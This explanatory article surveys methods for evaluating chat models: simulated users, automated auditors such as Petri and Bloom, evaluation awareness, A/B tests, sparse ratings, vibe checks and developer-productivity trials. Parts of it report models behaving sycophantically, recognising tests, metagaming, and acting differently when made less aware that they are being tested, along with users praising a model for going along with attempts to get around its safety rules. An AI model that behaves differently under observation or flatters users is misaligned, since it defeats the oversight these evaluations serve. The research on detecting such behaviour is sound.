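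Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with people and found UserLM-8b less realistic than GPT-4o. Their index of similarity to human customers combines behaviour, ratings and task success on a scale from 0 to 100. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and the best simulator 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The chatbot did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated instructions. A simulator that makes the chatbot's task harder is therefore not necessarily more realistic, though UserLM-8b may do better in ordinary chat, where its training data came from.

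Better instructions do not easily solve the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to imitate the habits they had observed in people, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Auditors that devise the scenario

Someone still has to give a user simulator its task. An *automated auditor* is a language model that invents the situation itself and plays every part except that of the model being tested. Anthropic turned to these auditors because models have far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand.

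Anthropic released Petri, a tool for exploration, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a *seed*. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a system prompt, user messages and any tool results, and can go back and try a different message if the first produces nothing useful. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds. Two auditors each used every seed, which produced 362 conversations for each model under test, and three judges scored each conversation, for a total of 1,086 scores.

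Bloom measures a single behaviour that the researcher already has in mind. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with examples if there are any, and works out what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
3. It acts out each scenario with the model under test until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
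4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a further model summarises the results.

Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. One published test covers "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's delusions, such as the belief that they can communicate telepathically with a pet. The researchers ran 100 five-turn conversations with each of 16 models and repeated the exercise three times.

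The researchers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts themselves. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as they did, with a correlation of 0.86. That figure may be inflated, because the researchers had written the judge's instructions partly by correcting Claude models' mistakes.

The researchers also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had deliberately introduced. They used system prompts to give models ten odd habits, hid those prompts from the judge, and compared each altered model with the original. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model did about as often as the altered one. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers gave Bloom the same description of each habit that they had used to create it. The result does not show that Bloom would detect something subtler or harder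 to describe.

The results also depend on the auditor, the model that acts out the scenarios. For one habit, an increasingly peppy manner, average scores for the altered and original models differed by about 6 points with some auditors but only 1 point with GPT-5. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a mathematical answer is correct, because the judge may be unable to tell.

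Petri's third version lets users adjust the auditor separately from the model under test, and it incorporates Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders can regard the results as neutral.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Invented conversations often look artificial to a language model. Anthropic showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of coding transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. It chose the audit only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor had real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work with, the figure rose to 32.8%, still below the 50% expected if Claude could not tell the two apart. Dish, an addition to Petri's third version, supplies the tested model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

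A model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the test misleading. The ability or tendency to recognise this is called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for unwanted aims or conduct. Finally, they looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

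| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

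The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, users were informally testing the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork.

The model mentioned being in a test much less often in its reasoning. Almost all of the 26.8% for scheming comes from one set of about 6,000 transcripts about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%. In eight of the other fourteen sets, the model never mentioned an alignment test, although the detector identified nearly every transcript as a test. A model could notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the absence of mentions does not prove that it was unaware.

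The model may notice a test without changing its behavior. Williams and colleagues had graders estimate how much the model's thoughts about being tested influenced its decisions, and the estimates were much higher in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But the graders inferred this influence from the model's reasoning and actions. A stronger experiment would be to make the same test more realistic and check whether the model behaves differently.

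Anthropic tried something close to this with Petri 2.0, rewriting the seeds and adding a checker that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. Most of the ten models tested misbehaved about as often as before, which suggests that recognizing the test had not made them behave much better.

However, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative in the more realistic version. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, amid mundane material, and some models missed them. The changes had made the test less likely to provoke misbehaviour as well as more realistic. Newer Claude models have misbehaved more when made less aware that they were being tested, while some other models have behaved better,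 so a team cannot correct its scores for this awareness by a standard amount.

Some signs of a test also can't be removed, because they are part of the task itself. Anthropic distinguishes these from clues in the surroundings, such as an implausible user. For example, a test of whether a model will abuse unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may be enough to suggest that the situation is a test.

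### From a test score to real use

Even a perfectly realistic set of invented conversations would not show how common a failure is in real use. A test's overall failure rate is the average of the model's failure rates in different kinds of situation, weighted by each kind's share of the test. Prevalence is the average of the same rates, weighted by each kind's share of real use. The designer chooses the shares in the test, usually to include plenty of situations in which the model might fail. For this reason, Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary. Bloom's rates also depend on how persistent its auditor is, since it may spend several turns trying to provoke the behaviour.

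Comparisons are safer, but they can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of a test consists of users who press the model to endorse a delusion, and such users make up 0.1% of real conversations:

| | Share of test | Share of real use | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users pressing a delusion | 50% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
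| Overall rate in the test | | | 10.05% | 5.1% |
| Overall rate in real use | | | 0.12% | 0.21% |

The new model fails half as often as the old one in the test but 1.75 times as often in real use. If it had done better in both rows, it would have come out ahead whatever the mix of situations. A ranking is therefore more likely to hold in real use if it holds within each kind of situation, provided the test includes the kinds that matter and the models behave in the test as they would in real use.

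The test also has to probe both models equally hard. Anthropic notes that a difference between two models' failure rates may partly reflect researchers not finding the version of a scenario that one of them handles worst. An unrealistic simulated user can also hide a real improvement. For example, a new model that has learned to ask for missing details gains little in the test if the simulated user volunteers everything.

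One check is to vary the set-up and see whether the ranking changes. Gupta and colleagues did this when ranking four Claude models by how much they favour their own work. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples given to the auditor, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every set-up, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of the other three is not.

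Comparing invented conversations with real ones gives stronger evidence. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations, for instance, the models ranked almost exactly as they had in Anthropic's invented ones. But many of those models came from different companies or generations, and successive versions of one chatbot may be much harder to tell apart.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area covered. If the ranking changes when people do the tasks, the team should not rely on the ranking from simulated users.

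## What do user ratings and live experiments measure?

Simulated users cannot come back the next week or switch to a competitor, so a developer runs an A/B test to find out whether real users do. Even specialists find the results hard to predict. Kohavi (2012), in a paper about surprising experiments at Microsoft, quotes a tester with five years' experience who guessed the outcome correctly only about a third of the time.

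### How a live test works

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tests a chat model that plays invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

1. Software assigns users at random to the new version or the current one, usually with about 10% of traffic in each group.
2. Each group uses its version for seven days while the company records activity.
3. Analysts calculate two averages for each group. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in the week (days, for example) in which a user was active. *Depth* is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.
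4. They express the difference as a percentage of the old version's result, called the *lift*, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Meta tested eight versions this way after the product's public launch in July 2024. One raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, while another left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%.

Other common outcomes are thumbs ratings, return visits, conversation length and side-by-side choices between two replies. A side-by-side choice covers only one turn, and the conversation can continue from only one of the replies. When Meta's paid annotators compare models this way, software randomly picks which reply the conversation continues from, so that the history does not favour either model.

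Live experiments normally assign people, not individual messages, at random. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) explain that this makes users statistically independent, so standard tests work for any outcome calculated per user. A rate per message must be corrected for repeated messages from the same person.

A test of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, shows the calculation. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared a new version with the old one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned on the seventh day was 2.60 percentage points higher with the new version. The standard error of a difference between two shares is

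√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

which is largest when both shares are one half. Here it cannot exceed 0.86 points. The gain is therefore at least three standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.3 points at its widest.

If the result is good, the company extends the new version to more users in stages, watching for faults that a smaller group was unlikely to reveal. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a test on 1% of the traffic of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Even a test that size can affect many people, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 12 million. A team therefore needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop the test. In the Ash test, a safety regression or a rise in distress or complaints would have ended the experiment.

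### What random assignment proves

Random assignment makes the groups using the old and new versions alike, apart from chance, in everything that could affect the result, including traits that nobody measured. If people chose their own version, enthusiasts would probably try the new one first, and they might have sent more messages anyway. Both groups are also observed during the same week, so a school holiday or news event affects them equally. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference.

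That conclusion applies only to the outcome the team measured. Kohavi describes a bug that caused Bing to show some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue also rose. The experiment correctly showed that the bug caused people to search more, presumably because they had not found what they wanted. A team that treated more searching as a sign of better results would have kept the bug. A chatbot's developer can make the same mistake. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

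The way a measure is calculated can also undo the benefit of randomisation. Meta's depth measure covers only users who were active during the test, and the new version may affect who those users are. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people with the old version are active and send 20 messages each. In a similar group of 1,000 with the new version, 500 people also send 20 each, and another 100, who would have been inactive with the old version, send 5 each. Average depth falls from 20 to 17.5, a lift of −12.5%, although the new version hasn't led anyone to send fewer messages and the total is 5% higher. Reporting breadth alongside depth, as Meta does, helps to reveal this.

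### Who presses the buttons

Users leave nearly all chatbot replies unrated, although ratings seem the most direct evidence of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant, Meta AI, receive a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations with a coding assistant inside Google. Users of BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot, rated more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports thumbs up on 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and thumbs down on 2.2%, although 69% of users never rated anything.

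Users leave few ratings, and these come disproportionately from certain subjects and moments. On Meta AI, hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations or personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give it to the final answer. Many also give a thumbs up while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a chat. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites figures from working products in which users rate some groups of topics 10 to 30 times as often as others.

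A team can correct for topic by weighting the ratings, as with a stratified sample. Within a topic, differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings are harder to correct for. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, and users rate 0.5% of the replies that satisfy them and 2% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 replies, 400 get a thumbs up and 400 a thumbs down, so approval appears to be 50%.

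Random assignment doesn't solve this problem if the new version changes who rates. Suppose it ends its replies with a friendly remark that prompts satisfied users to rate 0.75% of the time. It then gets 600 thumbs up and the same 400 thumbs down as before, so approval rises to 60% even though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

Something similar may have happened when Han and colleagues tested two versions of Meta AI trained to earn hearts. The milder version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the more aggressive one received 28% more. If the baseline rate was 0.1%, the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, while helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. The researchers also warn that pushing this training too far produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

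The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks. Each version answered at least a million messages. If each answered exactly a million, the milder version's gain would be about 97 hearts on top of 1,000, or 2.1 standard errors, without adjusting for people who give many hearts.

Ratings are somewhat related to later behaviour. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the user had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is roughly the difference between a 40% and a 42% chance of staying. But this is a correlation, and people who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

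Even a clear change over time is hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of users' thumbs ratings of Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, based on 42,857 ratings from each month. This 2.3-point drop is more than seven standard errors if the ratings are independent. It could just as easily reflect a change in who rated or what they asked as a change in Claude. According to the study, raters are a self-selected group, and absolute rates in this data do not describe general use.

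### Feedback in the conversation itself

Because so few people press a rating button, researchers have looked for feedback in what users write next. Someone who rephrases a question probably did not get the answer they wanted, and someone who thanks the chatbot probably did.

Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of developers' messages to Google's coding assistant. It detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number that had ratings. Roughly 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, perhaps because a user has to complain to get a better answer but gains little by giving praise. The model's labels matched human judgement 75% of the time. An early version often mislabelled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

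Sentiment was only weakly related to whether developers kept using the assistant. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation. The method also cannot be used on the third of conversations in which the user wrote only one message, because a developer who left with a perfect answer looks the same as one who gave up.

In ordinary chats, feedback is more common but harder to recognise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations from WildChat and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. But their definition of negative feedback includes requests for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis. Such a request may mean that the first answer was poor, or that the user had thought of an improvement.

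GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback in full conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A stronger model would probably do better, but its labels would still be guesses about what the user meant.

Users can also praise a chatbot for the wrong behaviour. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found many users trying to get around the model's safety rules and praising it for going along. A team that counted praise as success would score those replies as good.

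### Is a longer conversation better?

A long conversation can mean that the user is interested, or that their problem is still unsolved, as when a programmer keeps asking about code that does not work. Developers often treat length as a sign of interest. Meta's team recorded whether a user continued within ten minutes, assuming that people carry on when a reply engages them. But at Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

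In the Baidu test, users of the new system changed their queries 1.45% less often and spent 0.52% longer on the results. The system's developers counted both changes as improvements. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the extra time could also mean that people needed longer to find the answer.

It helps to separate the length of each visit from the number of visits:

messages per user = messages per conversation × conversations per user

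A user who sends twenty messages a week could be having two conversations of ten messages each or four conversations of five. The second pattern looks more like someone who gets quick help and comes back. A team that looked only at conversation length might think this user was losing interest.

People may return to a chatbot because they depend on it or because its last answer did not solve their problem, so more return visits do not prove benefit. A fall in expressed distress can also mislead. Before the live test, Zhu and colleagues simulated conversations with a version that chose its replies only to make users agree. This version raised the predicted return rate almost as much as the combination of 26 signals they eventually used, and its simulated users expressed less distress. But those users also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less rather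 than feeling better.

### After the first week

A seven-day test measures how people respond to a change while it is new. They may try the changed chatbot out of curiosity and then lose interest, a pattern called a *novelty effect*. Suppose a new version increases use by 10% in the first week, 4% in the second and nothing after that. The test would measure a 10% increase, but the average increase over a year is less than 0.3%.

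User ratings and live experiments can overrate a chatbot when its harms are delayed. If it wrongly reassures a user that she can stop taking her medicine, the effects may appear a month later, after her thumbs up has been counted and the test has ended.

Google studied a similar problem in advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that a change's effect during an experiment does not always predict its effect after users have adapted to it. Showing more advertisements may bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them all, an effect called *ads blindness*. After experiments on this effect, Google halved the number of search advertisements it showed on mobile devices.

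A team can detect such learning by giving two groups different versions for several months and then giving both the same one. If the groups still behave differently, the cause must be what they learned earlier. For a chatbot, this test could show whether months of overconfident answers had made people trust it less or check its answers less often.

Another approach is to withhold all changes from a *holdout group* of users for a long time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook use these groups to measure the combined effect of many experiments. This matters because separate gains cannot simply be added up. For instance, Nie and colleagues note that the growth in use across their releases did not come entirely from changes to the model. A chatbot company would have to keep an old model running for its holdout group, and those users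 would miss any safety improvements.

### One agreed criterion

When outcomes disagree, a team can pick one that favours the version it wanted to release. Specialists in online experiments therefore recommend choosing an *overall evaluation criterion* before the test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that revenue would be a poor choice for a search engine because a company could increase it by covering the page with advertisements. Bing instead weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, including how often each user comes back.

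For a chatbot, the criterion might combine return visits, side-by-side choices and a check on factual errors. Someone has to decide how many extra errors an extra return visit is worth, because that can't be determined by the experiment. Zhu and colleagues faced this choice when they designed the reward for their new version. In simulation, a combination of 39 signals increased predicted return by 1.98 points, compared with 1.54 for the 26-signal version. They rejected the 39-signal combination because users disclosed less. They acknowledge that they chose the weights by hand and the final version by their own judgement.

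Combining outcomes also doesn't make them independent. In the Ash test, ten of 13 behaviours moved in the intended direction, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the behaviours were independent. But appreciation and positive mood probably rise and fall together, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The most relevant outcome, a change in symptoms of depression, was missing because the company could not get enough users to complete a questionnaire.

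### Following people for weeks

Some researchers have measured users' well-being directly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned each of nine groups one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

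People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. As the researchers note, loneliness can be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without one.

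The design is still closer to what a developer needs than a week of usage data, because it lets the developer compare randomly assigned groups on an outcome that matters to the user. But it takes a month and depends on people answering questionnaires. Those who agree to take part and keep answering may differ from ordinary users.

### Harm behind an average gain

Even a large, well-run A/B test can favour a version that seriously harms some people. Suppose each group has a million users, of whom 1% are in emotional distress. The new version is warmer and more agreeable. Most people like it slightly more, but it encourages some distressed users to act on harmful beliefs:

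| | Users per group | Return, old version | Return, new version | Seriously harmed, old | Seriously harmed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 50% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50% | 51.09% | 200 | 400 |

The overall return rate rises by 1.09 points, which is highly statistically significant in a test of this size, but the number of people harmed doubles. Among 1.2 billion users, the same change would harm an extra 240,000 people.

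If the team counted only return visits, looking separately at users in distress would mislead it further, because their return rate rises by ten points and they would appear to have gained the most. The team has to count the harm itself. With a million users per group, the difference between 200 cases with the old version and 400 with the new would be unmistakable. With 6,700 users per group, the team would expect about one case with the old version and three with the new, too few to tell the versions apart.

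## How reliable is gut-feel judgement of a chat model?

One person can do a vibe check in an afternoon, before any user has seen the change, whereas a live experiment usually takes a week or more and exposes thousands of people to the new version. Many people who work with chat models start with a vibe check, and some trust their impressions over test scores. Whether that trust is justified depends on what they are judging and whether they ever find out that they were wrong.

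### What testers do

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers how they evaluate language models. Of these, 82% had done vibe checks, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' replies side by side. When judging a reply, 92% considered whether it was correct, 59% whether it was clear and 41% whether it fitted the way they work. Most (86%) had also come across a model that felt very different from what its scores on standard tests suggested, though the survey can't show whether the scores or the feelings were wrong. The volunteers had responded to posts aimed at a technical audience and only 6% were non-technical, so the figures do not describe chatbot users in general.

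The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They found that reviewers personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answers. One reviewer asked two models to explain a technical idea to a lay audience in terms of cooking, and praised a reply for being clear and familiar. Someone else might give the models a broken program and care only about whether the repaired version runs. Because the researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, the sample shows the range of what people do but not how common each habit is.

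Professionals also use gut-feel judgement. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, including a voice system for cars and a chatbot for training staff. Twelve of them begin with vibe checks, and one called these checks irreplaceable. Only three could explain at all clearly what they do during one.

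The most methodical interviewee designed a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, considered whether each reply would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and gave it a mark out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. Another interviewee used his first impressions to decide what a later, more formal test would measure. For that test, he generated many more replies with different models and settings and had users rate them.

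### A hundred well-chosen questions

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, has given a reason to take gut-feel judgements seriously. In a 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, she argued that each interaction with a model is often "quite high information" because it predicts how other interactions will go. She tries to map the model's behaviour by sending a message, altering it and seeing how the reply changes, and she aims to cover the whole range of conversations people could have with it. She thinks a hundred well-chosen questions may reveal more than thousands that differ only slightly.

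Her example was poetry. Many models respond to a plain request for a poem about the sun with something short, harmless and rhyming. She thought Claude's poems were far better when she gave it a long prompt that encouraged it to be fully creative. A tester who tried only the plain request, even a thousand times, would learn the model's default style but not what else it could do.

Statistics supports her preference for variety. Suppose a tester asks ten questions, each reworded 100 ways, and results for rewordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 20 independent ones, or about a fifth of what the tester would get from 100 unrelated questions.

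How well one conversation predicts others depends on the trait. Suppose the old version opens 10% of its replies with a compliment and the new version opens 70% that way. A tester who reads ten replies from each has a 99.8% chance of seeing more compliments from the new one. Tone, length, formatting and a fondness for certain phrases are often this easy to detect, so an experienced tester can describe a model's manner after a short conversation.

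A hundred ordinary conversations will probably not contain a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, so a tester's good impression of the model is very weak evidence that it has no such rare faults.

Well-chosen questions can help reveal a fault that is common in a particular setting. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations. Few people ask Claude for relationship advice, so a hundred conversations drawn at random would have had only about a 16% chance of containing an example. A tester who thought to write ten relationship questions would have had a 94% chance of seeing one, provided her questions provoked the fault as often as real ones did.

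A tester can miss a fault by not asking about the right topic or by ending the conversation too soon. Claude gave way more often when users argued with it, so a tester who read only its first replies might have seen much less sycophancy. She would also have had to think of asking about relationships. Even a good question would not have revealed Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 to testers whose requests reached the right servers.

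Askell's argument is therefore strongest for a model's general manner and weakest for rare faults in settings that nobody has thought to try.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple calculation for more than seventy years. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies of whether psychologists' judgement or a statistical rule predicted better from the same kind of data. He concluded that the evidence strongly favoured the rule, as *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts.

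Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of combining information about a person: the clinical method, in which someone thinks it over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and the mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

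On average, though, mechanical methods were only about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement at predicting health and behaviour, according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues. Mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

A vibe check usually ends in a clinical judgement, meaning that the tester weighs the evidence in her head. She has read fifty replies, among them an excellent piece of code, two clumsy jokes and an answer that missed the point, and must decide whether the new version is better. Research on prediction suggests that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. If that applies here, the team should ask her to mark each reply separately and then add up the marks by a rule chosen beforehand, much as the designer did with her spreadsheet.

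The finding is hard to apply to chatbots for two reasons. Researchers could compare experts with formulas because they eventually learned the outcome both had tried to predict, whereas a team judging a chatbot has to decide which outcome counts as "better" before it can use a formula. A formula also uses only the information that someone has chosen to record. If a new version starts flattering people in an unfamiliar way, a spreadsheet with columns only for accuracy and clarity won't record the change, but a tester may notice it in the first few minutes. A tester's intuition is therefore more useful for finding things to measure than for combining the measurements into a final judgement.

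### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have reliable intuitions, and two psychologists with opposing views, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to establish when. Kahneman studied biases in judgement, while Klein, according to McKinsey, which interviewed them both, studied how intuition helps people make good decisions in places such as fire scenes and intensive-care units. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that one should check whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. That opportunity depends largely on feedback, since people who never learn how their judgements turned out cannot correct them.

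A tester of chat models meets these conditions for some judgements and not for others:

| What she judges | How regular is it? | When does she learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| The version's usual tone | Very | Within minutes, by sending more messages |
| Whether an answer about a medicine is correct | Fairly, within one subject | When she or a specialist checks it |
| Which version users will come back to | Less, because users differ | After a live experiment, if someone tells her |
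| Whether months of use will harm some people | Unknown | Perhaps never |

In the first row she can become a real expert, because the model answers at once and she can test each hunch as often as she likes by changing a word and trying again, as Askell does. She may need to revise what she has learned with every new model, but she can do so quickly.

The third row is much less favourable. A tester who worked on all five major updates to GPT-4o would have had only five overall results to learn from, and each update changed so much that she could hardly have told which of her impressions were right. The experienced tester at Microsoft who guessed the results of experiments correctly only a third of the time probably had more feedback than this.

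A company could give its testers better feedback by having them write down specific predictions before each live experiment and scoring those predictions afterwards. A tester might predict, for instance, that new users will send fewer follow-up questions. If she got 35 of 50 such predictions right, her success rate would be 70%, with a 95% range of about 57% to 83% if the predictions were independent. If half of such predictions would come true by chance, this would show that she has some skill. The scores might also show that a tester is good at predicting complaints about tone but poor at predicting anything about code.

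### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Long experience with a tool does not guarantee good judgement of how much it helps. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of programmers by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had made them faster.

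The 95% range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its true size is uncertain, but the large speed-up the developers believed in was well outside that range. They could not easily have discovered the mistake alone, because each did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

Newer tools may well have made the developers faster, but METR has struggled to measure by how much. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

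METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. The finding that developers misjudged the early-2025 tools still stands, but it would be wrong to conclude from the first trial that AI still slows them down.

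The developers may still have had some sense of where AI would help most, even if they were wrong about how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated that AI saved 12% of working time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

People can err in either direction when they judge how much an AI tool has helped them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants underestimated how much GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had helped them. A team therefore cannot correct its testers' reports by subtracting a fixed amount for enthusiasm.

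The answer also depends on the wording of the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for things that would not otherwise have been worth doing. A tester who says a new model is "much better" may likewise be judging how quickly it produced something, or whether she needed the result.

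METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected.

All of this evidence concerns how people judge their own work, which is not quite the same as judging a chatbot's replies. But a tester who spends a week with the new version and compares it with her memory of the old one has the same problem as the developers, because she never sees how the old version would have handled that week's messages. Her problem is much easier to fix, since she can send the same message to both versions and read the two replies together, whereas a developer cannot do the same task twice as though for the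 first time.

### Whose impression is it?

Two careful people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it is good. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a team that gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. At another company, engineers watching a user try a voice system thought it had a bug because its response was only roughly related to her request, but she was delighted.

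Askell observes that some raters care a great deal about things others do not notice, such as whether a semicolon is correct. She considers this variety valuable in training data, where a very large number of ratings can cover many people's concerns. But it also means that the verdict of a vibe check by three colleagues depends on which three took part.

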